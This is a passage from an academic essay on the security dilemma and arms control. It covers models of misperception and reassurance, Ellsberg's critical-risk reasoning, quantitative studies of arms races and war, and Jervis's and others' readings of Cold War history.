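Players in Kydd's model may misjudge each other's motives, but they see each other's moves correctly. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) asked what happens when a rival mistakes a state's restraint for aggression. For example, a missile test might look like preparation for war, or a local commander might start a skirmish that the government never wanted.

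Mistaking a peaceful act for a hostile one can damage trust more when such mistakes are rare. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B is a security seeker, and that peaceful acts look hostile 5 per cent of the time. When A sees what looks like a hostile act, its confidence falls to 31 per cent. If peaceful acts look hostile only 1 per cent of the time, its confidence falls to 8 per cent, because A has less reason to think it has misread the act.

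What happens next depends on whether A knows that B has misread its restraint. If A knows, it can understand why B has become hostile and can keep showing restraint. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two security seekers in this position eventually settle into peace. If A does not know, B's hostility looks unprovoked, so A turns hostile too, which confirms B's suspicion. When mistakes are rare enough, one at the start of the relationship can trap two security seekers in permanent conflict.

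Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that rivals can escape a quarrel if they remember only the other side's latest move, as might happen when one generation of leaders inherits the quarrel from another. With the same 5 per cent chance of a mistake, leaders who know that a mistake has had ten opportunities to start the quarrel would put the chance that their rival is a security seeker at 0.78. The quarrel is now weak evidence of bad intentions, so eventually one side tries restraint again. Peace then lasts until the next mistake. The model resembles the history of Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought repeated civil wars from 1851 and hardline politicians negotiated the power-sharing agreement they signed in 1957.

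This result also qualifies Kydd's conclusion that tragic conflicts between security seekers should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. When memories are short, better information makes these conflicts start less often but last longer, so the share of time the rivals spend in conflict does not fall to zero.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each player cares only about the current round, so no player takes a risk now to earn trust later, which is how reassurance works in Kydd's theory. Governments that plan ahead might therefore escape some of these traps. The model also suggests a benefit of arms control that does not depend on how much a side gives up by signing. If inspectors and regular meetings let each side learn what the other thinks it has seen, a misunderstanding is less likely to become permanent.

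### Deception, cheap treaties and changes of government

Kydd's game may make deception look harder than it is. An expansionist state in the game has to deceive its rival only once before it benefits. A patient one might keep every agreement for years while it grew stronger. In the first Bayesian example, signing one limit that demanded little raised the estimate from 0.5 to 0.67. If all the states that signed it, both expansionists and security seekers, would also sign any similar limit, another signature would not change the estimate.

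The usual reply is to raise the stakes at each step, so that a deceiver eventually has to give up what it has been waiting for. Yoder and Haynes cite later models in which reassurance remains possible even when power is shifting between the two sides, when an expansionist state has the most reason to wait. These models show that a suitable concession can exist, but the laboratory results suggest that people may still fail to offer it or believe it.

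Doubt about whether attack or defence has the advantage can prevent cooperation even when the rival's character is not the obstacle. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) models this problem. Suppose each side measures the balance with an error of up to 1 point, and any true figure above 0 means that cooperation is safe if both sides cooperate. A state that measures 1.5 can be sure that the true figure is above 0, but its rival might measure 0.5 and be unsure. A state that measures 3.5 can be sure that its rival is sure too, but the rival might measure 1.5 and be unsure whether the state is sure. States with low measurements compete. States with slightly higher measurements then compete because they fear that their rival's is low, and the same reasoning applies to each higher measurement until no state cooperates.

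The effect occurs only if competing is the safer choice for a state that is very unsure what its rival will do. If the danger of being exploited is small enough compared with the gains from cooperation, the states can still cooperate. Acharya and Ramsay also found that talking often does not help, because a state that intends to compete still wants its rival to cooperate and will say whatever encourages that. Their model did not include costly signals, which they suspected would often work.

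Signing a treaty may be a weak signal of a state's intentions because states choose which treaties to sign. They prefer those that restrict weapons they did not want, and signing one of these shows very little. A treaty also restrains the other side, which gives an expansionist state a reason to sign. If Gray was right that the Soviet Union gained more than it lost from the ABM Treaty, the Soviet signature was weak evidence of peaceful aims.

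By this reasoning, a unilateral cut should be more convincing than a treaty. Bowen found the opposite among American officials, who preferred agreements with clear, measurable limits. This shows that treaties can persuade officials, but not that the officials were right. To judge that, an observer has to ask what an expansionist state would have lost by accepting the terms.

Even a convincing signal shows only what the present government wants. Suppose a costly limit has raised the estimated probability that a rival is a security seeker to 0.86, but there is a 0.3 chance that a new government will take power within ten years. If the new government is equally likely to be a security seeker or expansionist, the estimate for ten years ahead is 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.75. If it is certain to be expansionist, the estimate is about 0.6. American officials made a similar judgement in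 1988, when they believed Gorbachev but hesitated to change their view of the Soviet Union.

Offensive realists conclude that a state should prepare for the worst its rival might become. But doing so may frighten the rival's present government and strengthen the hardliners who want to replace it. Some arms limits also protect a state if its rival's intentions change, because a new government would need time to replace the weapons its predecessor had destroyed.

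## What arms control can do while hostility lasts

Reassurance succeeds only if a rival changes its mind about the state trying to reassure it. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin justified arms control without assuming such a change. They based their case on the interest that even enemies share in avoiding an unwanted war, so a government could pursue arms control without first deciding whether its rival was frightened or expansionist.

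Schelling had explained a year earlier why such cooperation does not need trust, in an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American scholarly journal *Daedalus*. He thought the two sides might struggle to reach a real understanding until both admitted their distrust. He gave the example of ancient despots who hated each other but exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. A ruler whose son lived at a rival's court had good reason to keep his word, whatever he felt about the rival. Schelling added that such arrangements might have eased tension enough for "a little affection to grow up in later generations", but they did not depend on that affection. In the same issue, the political scientist William Fox wrote that any trust between the Soviet and non-Soviet worlds would result from arms control and was not a condition for it.

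### The two postulates

Jervis identified two postulates behind this approach. The first is that hostile states almost always share important interests in their military policies. The arms control theorists argued that weapons gave the United States and the Soviet Union major reasons to cooperate. Most people assumed that the two countries' interests conflicted most sharply over weapons, though even hardened cold warriors accepted that they could negotiate about some things.

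The second postulate is that arms control is compatible with sound military policy. This follows if the main purpose of armed forces is to prevent a war that would ruin both sides. A state that expects to fight and win gains from anything that weakens its enemy, but one that mainly wants to avoid war can gain from a change that makes its enemy safer too.

Some of the resulting advice sounded odd to people who equated arms control with disarmament. Schelling pointed out that arms control could cost more money than it saved and might require more weapons of certain kinds. He also saw an advantage in weapons that could destroy cities but not missiles, because they could punish an attack without giving either side a reason to start one.

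Exchanging information could also help. Schelling imagined two states that each feel reasonably safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. Suppose A has 100 and B has 150, so both are safe. If A cannot count B's missiles and fears there may be 700, it needs more than 350 to feel safe. But 350 is more than twice B's 150, so B has to build more too. An accurate count would have spared both the expense of building more missiles, even if they remained enemies.

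Schelling did not think that such cooperation always needed a treaty. When he wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything, and each probably expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Global Security Review's *No Treaty, No Panic* notes that this left American and Russian nuclear forces without formal limits. Informal restraint has become more important since then. It can work without trust, but it has a weakness that Schelling recognised. Without a written text, each side has to judge correctly from the other's actions why it is holding back and what it expects in return.

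### Why a peaceful state might strike first

The theorists of 1960 were most concerned with crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains enough by striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, set out the reasoning in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), in which a government compares the value of avoiding all-out war, of striking first and of suffering the first blow.

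Suppose a government values peace at 0 and suffering the first blow at −100. If the rival's missiles are easy to destroy, striking first is worth −20, because few would survive to retaliate. If they are well protected, striking first is worth −90. The value of waiting depends on how likely the government thinks an attack is.

| Estimated chance that the rival will attack | Value of waiting | Better choice if the rival's missiles are vulnerable | Better choice if they are protected |
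|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.1 | −10 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.3 | −30 | Strike | Wait |
| 0.8 | −80 | Strike | Wait |
| 0.95 | −95 | Strike | Strike |

When the missiles are vulnerable, striking first is better than striking second by 80 points. In calm times this makes no difference, because an attack seems so unlikely that waiting is clearly better. But once a government puts the chance of an attack above 0.2, it does better by attacking first, even if it prefers peace. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". Protecting the missiles raises the threshold to 0.9.

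Low thresholds are especially dangerous when both sides have them. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players can frighten each other into war. If a false alarm brings A close to its threshold, B has more reason to expect an attack and moves closer to its own, which gives A more to fear. Ellsberg thought this interaction mattered most when both thresholds were low.

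A new weapon can therefore make a state less safe even if it strengthens the state's forces. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to place unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy the missiles by attacking first, so they would hardly reduce its gain from doing so, but they would do it great harm if the United States attacked first. Suppose the Soviet Union originally values striking first at −50 and suffering the first blow at −100, so its threshold is 0.5. If the new missiles change these values to −52 and −160, the threshold falls to about 0.33. The Soviet Union would then attack on weaker evidence that the United States was about to attack.

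Ellsberg preferred submarines, missiles in hardened shelters and bombers kept in the air, which could survive an attack without making an American first strike much more effective. Schelling also wanted the two sides to agree in advance how they would communicate in an emergency, and to station observers who could quickly check whether an alarming event was an accident. Proposals for channels the US and China could use to communicate during incidents are based on similar reasoning.

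The same logic implies that a state should want its enemy's missiles to be safe from attack. *Le débat sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité* (Jervis 1989) argues that a state that wants peace may feel more secure if its rival's forces are secure, even though it could no longer attack them successfully. Jervis later noted that the early arms control literature rarely said that the United States would be better off if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy.

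### Jervis's criticism

Jervis accepted both postulates within limits, but he thought the approach focused on a lesser cause of war. It treated the two sides as interchangeable, as the table above does, whereas Kant, Marx and Woodrow Wilson had all argued, in different ways, that certain kinds of states cause wars. If one side is highly aggressive, the first postulate can still hold, but the second becomes doubtful. A state facing an aggressor may need to threaten the aggressor's missiles. This makes military sense but is bad for crisis stability.

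Jervis also thought that the usual account paid too much attention to the gap between striking first and striking second, and too little to what a state expects from peace. Ellsberg's formula includes the value of peace. In the example with vulnerable missiles, suppose a government expects its position to deteriorate and values continued peace at −15 instead of 0. Its threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. If it values peace at −25, it will strike even if it is certain that its rival will not, because striking first is worth −20.

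Protecting the missiles would still restrain this government, since its threshold would rise to about 0.87 even if it valued peace at −25. Jervis's objection is therefore weaker for nuclear war than for past wars. He acknowledged this, and found it hard to see how a war with enormous costs could start unless a government thought war was inevitable and preferred to strike first.

He thought it hard to find even one earlier war that was inadvertent, in the sense that both sides would have preferred to return to the previous situation as soon as the fighting began. States had fought over territory, dominance, nationalism and ideology, and limits on weapons do not settle these disputes. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, makes a similar argument about Pearl Harbor and the First World War, the latter of which he says most historians now attribute to deliberate political decisions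 and not to mobilisation timetables alone.

The absence of inadvertent wars so far is only limited evidence about nuclear crises, which have been few and leave much less time for decisions. Jervis's own account of the Cuban missile crisis shows that the danger of inadvertent war was real. A local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane against Moscow's wishes, which helped persuade President Kennedy that he could not let the crisis continue. According to the historian Arthur Schlesinger, whom Jervis quotes, Kennedy feared human error more than Khrushchev's intentions.

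The belief that safety requires superiority creates a deep security dilemma, because two states can both have missiles that survive an attack, but only one can have the stronger force. Jervis concluded that arms control is pointless or even dangerous for a government that believes only superiority deters war.

Such a government will also find crisis stability harder to achieve, because it cares how many weapons each side would have left after an exchange. Suppose each side has 100 missiles and needs two warheads to destroy one enemy missile. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker could use all 100 and destroy only 50. With ten warheads on each, it could destroy all 100 with 20 missiles and have 80 left. Leaders who expect any nuclear war to devastate both countries will see little benefit in having those 80 missiles, but leaders who think the surviving missiles would decide the war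 may want to strike first in a crisis.

Jervis judged that aggression and long-run spirals of hostility and fear had each caused more wars than crisis instability, which he regarded as an extreme, fast-acting form of the security dilemma. A treaty might therefore remove the temptation to strike first in a crisis without reducing the suspicion that had built up over years and led to it.

### When stability makes limited aggression safer

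Removing the temptation to start a nuclear war can also make smaller wars more attractive, a problem scholars call the stability–instability paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) traces a clear statement of it to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart in 1956, although it later became associated with the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Schelling and Halperin also wrote that agreements that made escalation less likely might make local wars more likely, but they thought this could be a reasonable trade-off.

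Suppose a state would gain 10 from a limited attack and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the attack has a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss is 20, so the state holds back. If an agreement reduces the chance to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is 5, and the state attacks. The agreement has made a limited war less likely to escalate, but it has raised the risk of nuclear war arising from such an attack from zero to 0.5 per cent, because the attack now happens. If the agreement had reduced the chance of escalation from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, the state would still have held back.

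During the Cold War, this reasoning worried people who thought the Soviet Union could conquer Western Europe with conventional forces. If neither superpower could sensibly start a nuclear war, the American promise to defend its allies might not be believed. Gray concluded that the United States should not accept so much crisis stability. Jervis replied that no one can be sure a limited war will stay limited. Leaders know they may lose control of events, so attacking an ally remains frightening even when both sides' missiles are secure.

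Jervis accepted that arms control could in principle reduce the danger of escalation too much. If leaders came to believe that crises were safe, they would feel freer to provoke them and would act more boldly during them. But he thought this was a distant prospect, because large military organisations are too complicated for anyone to reduce that danger almost to zero.

His reply implies that a danger arms control tries to reduce also helps protect allies. Schelling worked both on reducing this danger and on using it. Gavin recounts that during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim mainly to show Soviet leaders the risk of a wider war, and only secondarily to destroy targets. The American defence official Paul Nitze objected that the Soviets might answer three weapons with six, the United States might then use twelve, and so on until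 somebody decided to launch a full first strike.

Kroenig and Trager looked for the paradox in the record of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992. Their main measure counted a pair of states as stable if each could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. A shift from instability to stability was associated with a 950 per cent increase in the probability of a military dispute. They also found evidence that states had not simply acquired these forces because they expected a conflict.

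The result is limited evidence against arms control. It rests on only 46 disputes, which included threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The measure also distinguishes states that can retaliate from states that cannot, whereas most agreements Schelling had in mind would have made existing forces safer. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that some models predict the opposite effect. Nuclear instability may make a state with strong conventional forces more cautious, which can encourage a weaker rival to challenge it. Scholars have disagreed about whether India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999 because of their nuclear tests the year before or in spite of them.

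### Less danger without less hostility

The calculations in this section hold even if both sides remain as hostile as before. If both rivals move their missiles to submarines, each may have much less reason to strike first while still wanting the other's territory or fearing its ambitions. Gavin argues that the superpowers reached an understanding over Germany and Berlin in 1963, when the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority, and that détente broke down in the 1970s, after they had achieved strategic stability. He claims only that stability did not produce good relations, not that it caused the breakdown.

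A supporter of the spiral model and a supporter of the deterrence model could therefore back the same treaty to protect both sides' missiles. If the two countries avoided war for twenty years, both supporters could say the treaty had worked, but they would still disagree about whether it had made the rival less hostile.

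## What history shows about the direction of cause

If weapons make rivals hostile, arms races should sometimes come before the hostility, but if hostility produces the weapons, they should come after it. Political scientists have investigated the order by counting hundreds of disputes, and historians by reading Cold War records.

### Counting arms races and wars

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace compared 99 disputes between great powers to see which became wars. Both sides had been arming rapidly before 28 of the disputes, and 23 of those 28 ended in war, compared with 3 of the 71 disputes without an arms race.

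Diehl (1983) challenged this strong result in *Arms Races and Escalation*. He objected to Wallace's index of arms races and his coding of disputes, then tried to repeat the study on serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He found a difference so small that it could easily have been chance. Miller (2025) summarises the objections in *Simple tests for arms races war*, a statistics lesson that reproduces the figures. He notes that Wallace never published his measurements, that Diehl could not reproduce them, and that the index may have counted cases in which only one side was arming.

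Most of Wallace's supporting evidence also came from the two world wars, which he divided into separate disputes between pairs of countries. One of his cases was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over. If eight pairs of countries arm and then fight in the same war, they count as eight successes for the theory under this method, although a single crisis may have drawn them all in.

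Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the argument by combining the competing methods. She applied two measures of arms races, one of them Diehl's, to different collections of disputes. Disputes were more likely to become wars after an arms race whichever combination she used, and removing the contested world war cases made little difference. She also found that many disputes Wallace and Diehl had counted as arms races without a war were between countries that fought each other within five years.

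Miller ran a similar test on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, counting as wars only those that killed at least 1,000 people. He warned that his measure of military build-ups was still provisional. The table gives his figures with the earlier ones. Sample's figures come from the test that used Diehl's measure on all disputes between major powers.

| | Disputes after an arms race | Wars among them | Wars expected if arms races made no difference | Disputes without an arms race | Wars among them |
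|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 7.4 | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 13 | 3 (23%) | 1.8 | 73 | 9 (12%) |
| Sample | 53 | 14 (26%) | 6.4 | 204 | 17 (8%) |
| Miller | 95 | 20 (21%) | 8.2 | 2,229 | 180 (8%) |

The expected figures come from the overall rate of war. In Sample's data, 31 of 257 disputes, or about 12 per cent, became wars. At that rate, 53 disputes would produce 6.4 wars, but the actual number was 14.

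Since Wallace, researchers have found that war is roughly two to three times as likely after an arms race. But about three-quarters of the disputes that followed arms races ended without war, and in Miller's data 180 of the 200 wars began without a mutual build-up. Even identifying an arms race takes judgement. Nioutsikos, who traced Greek and Turkish build-ups back to 1828, argues that quantitative methods are only a start.

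### One set of figures, two explanations

A higher risk of war after arms races does not show that the arms raised the risk. Suppose 1,000 pairs of states each have a dispute. Very hostile pairs go to war 30 per cent of the time and other pairs 5 per cent, whether or not they have been in an arms race. The pairs divide as follows.

| | Very hostile pairs | Other pairs | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 120 | 80 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
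| No arms race | 80 | 720 | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

These invented figures are close to the ones Miller found, and two quite different histories could have produced them.

In one possible history, hostility comes before arms races. Two hundred pairs of states are already very hostile, and 60 per cent of them start an arms race, compared with 10 per cent of the other pairs. The weapons have no effect on the number of wars, so there would still be 100 wars if a treaty prevented every arms race.

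In the other history, all 1,000 pairs start out on equally good terms. Two hundred of them begin to race, perhaps because somebody has invented a new weapon, and the race makes 60 per cent of them very hostile. Only 10 per cent of the others become very hostile. In this history, a treaty that prevented every arms race would have reduced the number of wars from 100 to 75.

Comparing only equally hostile pairs does not distinguish the two histories. In both, very hostile pairs go to war 30 per cent of the time whether or not they have an arms race, so arms appear to have no effect. In the first history, the comparison correctly removes an effect that was never real. In the second, arms races lead to war by making pairs hostile, so holding hostility fixed hides their real effect.

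Controlling for rivalry is difficult because researchers often identify rivals by how many disputes the two countries have had, and an earlier arms race may have helped cause those disputes. The results also conflict. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl found that the danger depended heavily on rivalry, with arms races making war more likely in rivalries that had already been through many disputes. A year later Sample found that mutual build-ups went with war both between rivals and between countries that were not rivals. Her result makes it less likely that rivalry explains the whole link, but countries outside a recognised rivalry can still arm because they expect to fight.

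Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample's earlier article by asking for a better theory before more correlations. They wanted tests that could show whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. The spiral model describes an indirect link, in which arms cause hostility and hostility leads to war. The link is spurious if, for example, a quarrel over territory causes both the arms race and the war.

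Rider (2013), in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, found that arms races were most likely where states were already competing over something important. This favours the view that political conflict usually comes before the arms race. The race could still add to the conflict, since a state with a real grievance can also become frightened.

### Build-ups that prevent a dispute

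A study that looks only at disputes leaves out any build-up that deterred a rival from starting one. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals have an arms race and 100 do not. Among the pairs with an arms race, only 10 have a dispute, and 3 of those go to war. Among the others, 50 have a dispute, and 5 go to war. Someone who studied only the disputes would find that 30 per cent of those with an arms race ended in war, compared with 10 per cent of those without, even though the pairs with an arms race fought fewer wars.

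In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Gibler, Rider and Hutchison avoided this problem by identifying arms races between rivals whether or not a dispute followed. Disputes and wars were more common after arms races, which counts against the idea that mutual build-ups usually deter. But only 13 of the 79 wars between 1816 and 1992 followed an arms race.

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, reached a conclusion more favourable to deterrence. They followed military spending and armed conflict in 161 countries over 75 years. Governments often spend more because they expect to fight, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. Even so, conflict did not become more likely in the two or three years after an increase. Ten years after a 12 per cent increase, conflict was 2 per cent less likely. The countries were in conflict in about 26 per cent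 of the years studied, so its likelihood fell by only about half a percentage point.

Most of these conflicts were civil wars, though, and a government that arms against rebels is not in a spiral with another state. For conflicts between states, the country figures showed no clear effect. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked at pairs of countries, combined spending had no clear effect on direct fighting between them either. They found a fall in conflict only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, and that sample contained just 61 conflicts.

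The long-run effect also depended on the type of government. After a 12 per cent increase in spending, conflict became 3.6 per cent less likely for democracies and 0.84 per cent more likely for autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro infer that the purpose of the spending matters, because democracies less often start wars of aggression. But type of government is a crude guide to a state's aims, since Stalin and Gorbachev led the same one-party state with different aims.

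These studies examine what happens when states arm, so they don't test arms control itself. A rival's reaction to restraint may not be the reverse of its reaction to a build-up. Coe and Dalton (2023) count only two attempts to limit arming comprehensively, one among the major powers between the world wars and one between the superpowers at the start of the Cold War. With so few cases, conclusions depend heavily on what the leaders involved wanted and feared.

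### Jervis's tests for the Cold War

In his 2001 essay on the Cold War, Jervis argued that behaviour alone would seldom show whether two states were in a security dilemma. If it did, the governments themselves could have recognised their situation and tried to deal with it. Scholars therefore had to use the archives.

He said they should expect to find there that each side had seen its own policy as a defence of the existing situation and had feared that the other was aggressive or might become so. Each would have regretted the conflict and looked for ways to ease it, while suspecting that the other's friendly gestures were a trick. It would have taken opportunities to expand only when it thought its safety required it. The two sides could still have had real disputes, but the main obstacle to settling them would have been fear of exploitation. If each had been able to read the other's files,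 they would have avoided much of the conflict.

Jervis did not expect a clear answer, since historians still disagree about whether a security dilemma caused the First World War. He also saw why people might want to believe that a security dilemma caused the Cold War. This "no fault" explanation would have helped the United States and the Soviet Union reconcile if the Soviet Union had survived.

### Why Stalin was hard to reassure

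Stalin fails several of these tests. He took opportunities to expand in northern Iran, Turkey and Korea. Jervis considered defensive explanations for the first two. In Iran Stalin may have wanted only the oil, which the Western powers wanted too, and in Turkey he may have wanted a safer frontier and the old tsarist borders. But success in either country would probably have led to further Soviet gains, and Jervis thought Stalin almost certainly knew this. Stalin did pass up some opportunities, most obviously in Greece, but mainly where he expected strong Western resistance, and an expansionist leader would have done the same.

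Even if Stalin mainly wanted security, Jervis found it hard to see what would have given it to him. The United States would have had to withdraw completely from Western Europe, and much of the continent would have had to defer to Moscow as Finland did. Stalin had no true colleagues and treated his rivals as mortal threats. As a Communist, he also believed that capitalist states were bound to be hostile. His correspondence with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in late 1945 shows that he thought the Americans and British respected only strength.

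Stalin also had reasons to avoid better relations. Foreign enemies helped him justify repression and his absolute power, and contact with Westerners could weaken people's faith in Communism. Lower tension was therefore a danger to him, whereas the spiral model assumes that both sides would welcome an end to the tension if they could safely have it.

Jervis accepted that the United States could have done more to calm Soviet fears while it alone had nuclear weapons. But he could not imagine any reasonable arms control offer that would have persuaded Stalin to do without them, since only the capitalists would still have known how to build a bomb.

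Maxim Litvinov, a former Soviet foreign minister, privately warned the American journalist Richard Hottelet in 1946 that Moscow would answer Western concessions with further demands. His warning closely matches the deterrence model.

Khrushchev's later criticism of Stalin's policy sounds more like the spiral model. In 1957 he told a closed meeting of the party's Central Committee that short-sighted Soviet policies had driven Turkey and Iran towards the United States and Britain. Jervis agreed that these policies had made the Soviet Union less safe. But Khrushchev did not say whether the Soviet Union should have settled for less or only pursued its aims more tactfully, so his remarks do not show that he was a security seeker.

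### Two governments that could not accept the same world

Stalin's successors thought lasting peace was more likely, partly because their own nuclear arsenal was growing, but they still did not accept the world as it was. In Vienna in 1961, Kennedy proposed to Khrushchev that they keep their contest of ideas from harming either country's vital interests. Khrushchev asked whether he meant that Communism should exist only where it already did. If so, Khrushchev said, conflict was inevitable, because nobody could confine an idea. He denied that the Soviet Union was imposing its system on anyone and said that Communism would triumph through social development.

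Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, made the same point in a memorandum that the party leadership adopted in 1967. He wrote that the United States was trying to preserve the status quo and stop the spread of Communism, and that this was impossible. Americans would have seen a fair compromise in an agreement to leave things as they were, but Soviet leaders saw an attempt to hold back history.

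American leaders did not think they could keep the world as it was. Their first official statement of Cold War aims, in 1948, called for reducing Soviet power until it no longer threatened other countries. A State Department planning paper of 1952 assumed that one side would gain and the other decline. Jervis thought every president had shared that assumption except Jimmy Carter in his first years in office.

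In theory, two countries that can each survive a nuclear attack and retaliate should find it easy to feel safe. Jervis named two beliefs that prevented this. American leaders thought they had to keep proving they would risk all-out nuclear war, because such a war made so little sense that others might doubt the threat. They also feared that each loss would lead to others, a belief known as the domino theory.

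This was at least partly a misperception. As Jervis observed in 1988, neither superpower suffered much from retreats that it had expected to be damaging and dangerous. The Americans had feared that defeat in Vietnam would greatly increase Communist influence in South-East Asia, but it did not. If they had known this, they could have tolerated more Soviet gains. But the Soviet Union would still have wanted those gains, so correcting the American mistake would have removed only part of the conflict.

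Jervis concluded that even the best diplomacy probably could not have ended the Cold War. Temporary thaws were possible, but ending it required fundamental change in the Soviet Union. He found nothing in the available Soviet documents to suggest that Moscow would have reciprocated any realistic American peace initiative. He acknowledged that even complete records might not answer the question, and governments rarely write down how they would respond to offers nobody has made. His case is strongest for Stalin's lifetime. Bowen's research in Soviet sources shows that later leaders made several sincere attempts at reassurance that American officials did not believe.

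### Where weapons added to the conflict

Jervis judged the arms competition separately and set a test for it too. The security dilemma would be the wrong explanation if either side had been willing to pay heavily for superiority in order to force political changes on the other. Some American commanders did want superiority for this purpose, but most of the civilians who wanted it were looking for insurance in case of war, a stronger deterrent or protection from critics at home.

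After the mid-1960s, fear of falling behind drove both sides, but the details of the nuclear balance did not influence how their leaders acted in crises. Each side still tended to think that the other wanted superiority for political leverage. Jervis concluded that building up arms had by then begun to cause conflict as well as reflect it, and that more empathy and political skill could have helped both countries.

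He saw the same process even more clearly in Europe. The Soviet Union kept a large army there, equipped and trained to attack. He found no reason to think that its leaders seriously considered an unprovoked all-out attack after 1950, but Western governments had to assume the worst. The United States responded with larger nuclear forces and more ways to use them if the Soviet army invaded, and these forces threatened the Soviet Union in turn. An earlier Soviet change to a defensive posture would have reassured the West and served Soviet interests.

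Fear did not always lead to more hostility. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, claimed that by the early 1950s Stalin thought the United States was preparing an unprovoked war. Jervis observed that this fear, if Stalin did feel it, made him more cautious, whereas under the spiral model he would have responded with arms and hostility. In the Cuban missile crisis, fear led each side to ask for less than it could probably have obtained.

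The Cold War therefore supports different models for different parts of the conflict. The political struggle would have continued without an arms race, but by the late 1960s the arms race was making it worse. On this view, arms control could have removed the hostility that the weapons had added, but not the disagreement about the future of the world.

### Garthoff and Pipes on the end of the Cold War

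Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official, and Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, disagreed about whether American pressure had helped to end the Cold War. Pipes said in an interview for the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that the Soviet Union was striving for global hegemony by military, political and economic means. According to a reader's letter in Commentary, he argued in a 1984 article that the causes of Soviet aggression lay in the system itself. On that view, restraint could not remove them.

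Pipes expected that the Soviet system might have to change. According to Time, his theory while he worked in the White House was that growing economic problems would either force Moscow to reform at home or provoke it into dangerous adventures abroad. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he published an article subtitled "The Hard-Liners Had It Right".

He was replying to Garthoff's *The Great Transition*, a history of the end of the Cold War that draws on formerly secret Soviet documents and interviews with officials on both sides. Garthoff thought the key development was the arrival of Gorbachev, who recognised that the Soviet view of the world had failed and set out to end the conflict. "Only a Soviet leader could have ended the Cold War", he wrote. According to the historian Thomas Maddux, Garthoff argued that Reagan's hard line made Soviet officials more resistant to Gorbachev's initiatives.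 Jervis noted that Garthoff gave American actions only a small part in the outcome, and mostly a harmful one.

Garthoff's account of the American hard line fits the spiral model, because threats strengthened the people in Moscow who least wanted to compromise. Pipes's view fits the deterrence model, though he added that enough pressure might eventually change the rival's system. But both men thought the decisive change happened inside the Soviet Union, and neither thought arms control was its main cause.

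If the American build-up forced the Soviet Union to reform, it should have added noticeably to the Soviet military burden. Gray found that Soviet military effort under Brezhnev did not follow American spending, although he made an exception for large changes. His finding makes it harder to argue that the build-up forced reform.

In *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, Leffler (2018) judges that Reagan's contribution to ending the Cold War was important but smaller than Gorbachev's, and that it owed less to the arms build-up than to Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons and slow the arms race. That wish led Reagan to make overtures to Soviet leaders. He may therefore have helped most when he acted as spiral theorists recommend, although a supporter of Pipes could reply that the overtures worked because the build-up had come first.

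### Gorbachev's concessions

The Gorbachev period is the hardest case to interpret because so much changed at once. Within a few years of coming to power in 1985, he had begun to reform the Soviet system, given up the idea that international politics was a struggle between classes, agreed to eliminate a class of missiles and announced large troop cuts.

Jervis argued in 1991 that these internal changes explained the success of arms control better than new technology, clever proposals or shifts in the balance of power. The changes had affected the whole range of Soviet foreign policy. If arms control had been driving the improvement, one would expect military policy to change first and other policies to follow. He did not claim that every agreement required extensive reform, and the superpowers had already signed some under Brezhnev.

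Kydd reads the same events as successful reassurance. In his account, Gorbachev's concessions were costly signals, and Western leaders came to trust him because an expansionist Soviet government would not have made them.

Both readings can be partly right. Jervis explains why the Soviet Union offered the concessions, and Kydd explains why the West believed them. A change in Moscow's political aims could have caused the arms cuts, which could then have reduced Western hostility. In that case, arms control would have been necessary to end the Cold War but not the original cause of its end.

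Kydd and Jervis disagree more clearly about what would have happened if Gorbachev had reformed the country but kept its armed forces as they were. Kydd's reasoning implies that the West would have had much less evidence of his intentions and more reason to remain suspicious. Jervis's reasoning implies that Soviet weapons would have become less alarming as political relations improved, just as Americans never worried about British ones. Gorbachev changed both the country and its armed forces, so history does not show which would have happened.

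The American reaction to Gorbachev's troop cuts in 1988 gives a partial answer to whether arms control can cause détente. Because officials doubted that he would stay in power, the cuts changed their opinion of him more than their opinion of the Soviet state.

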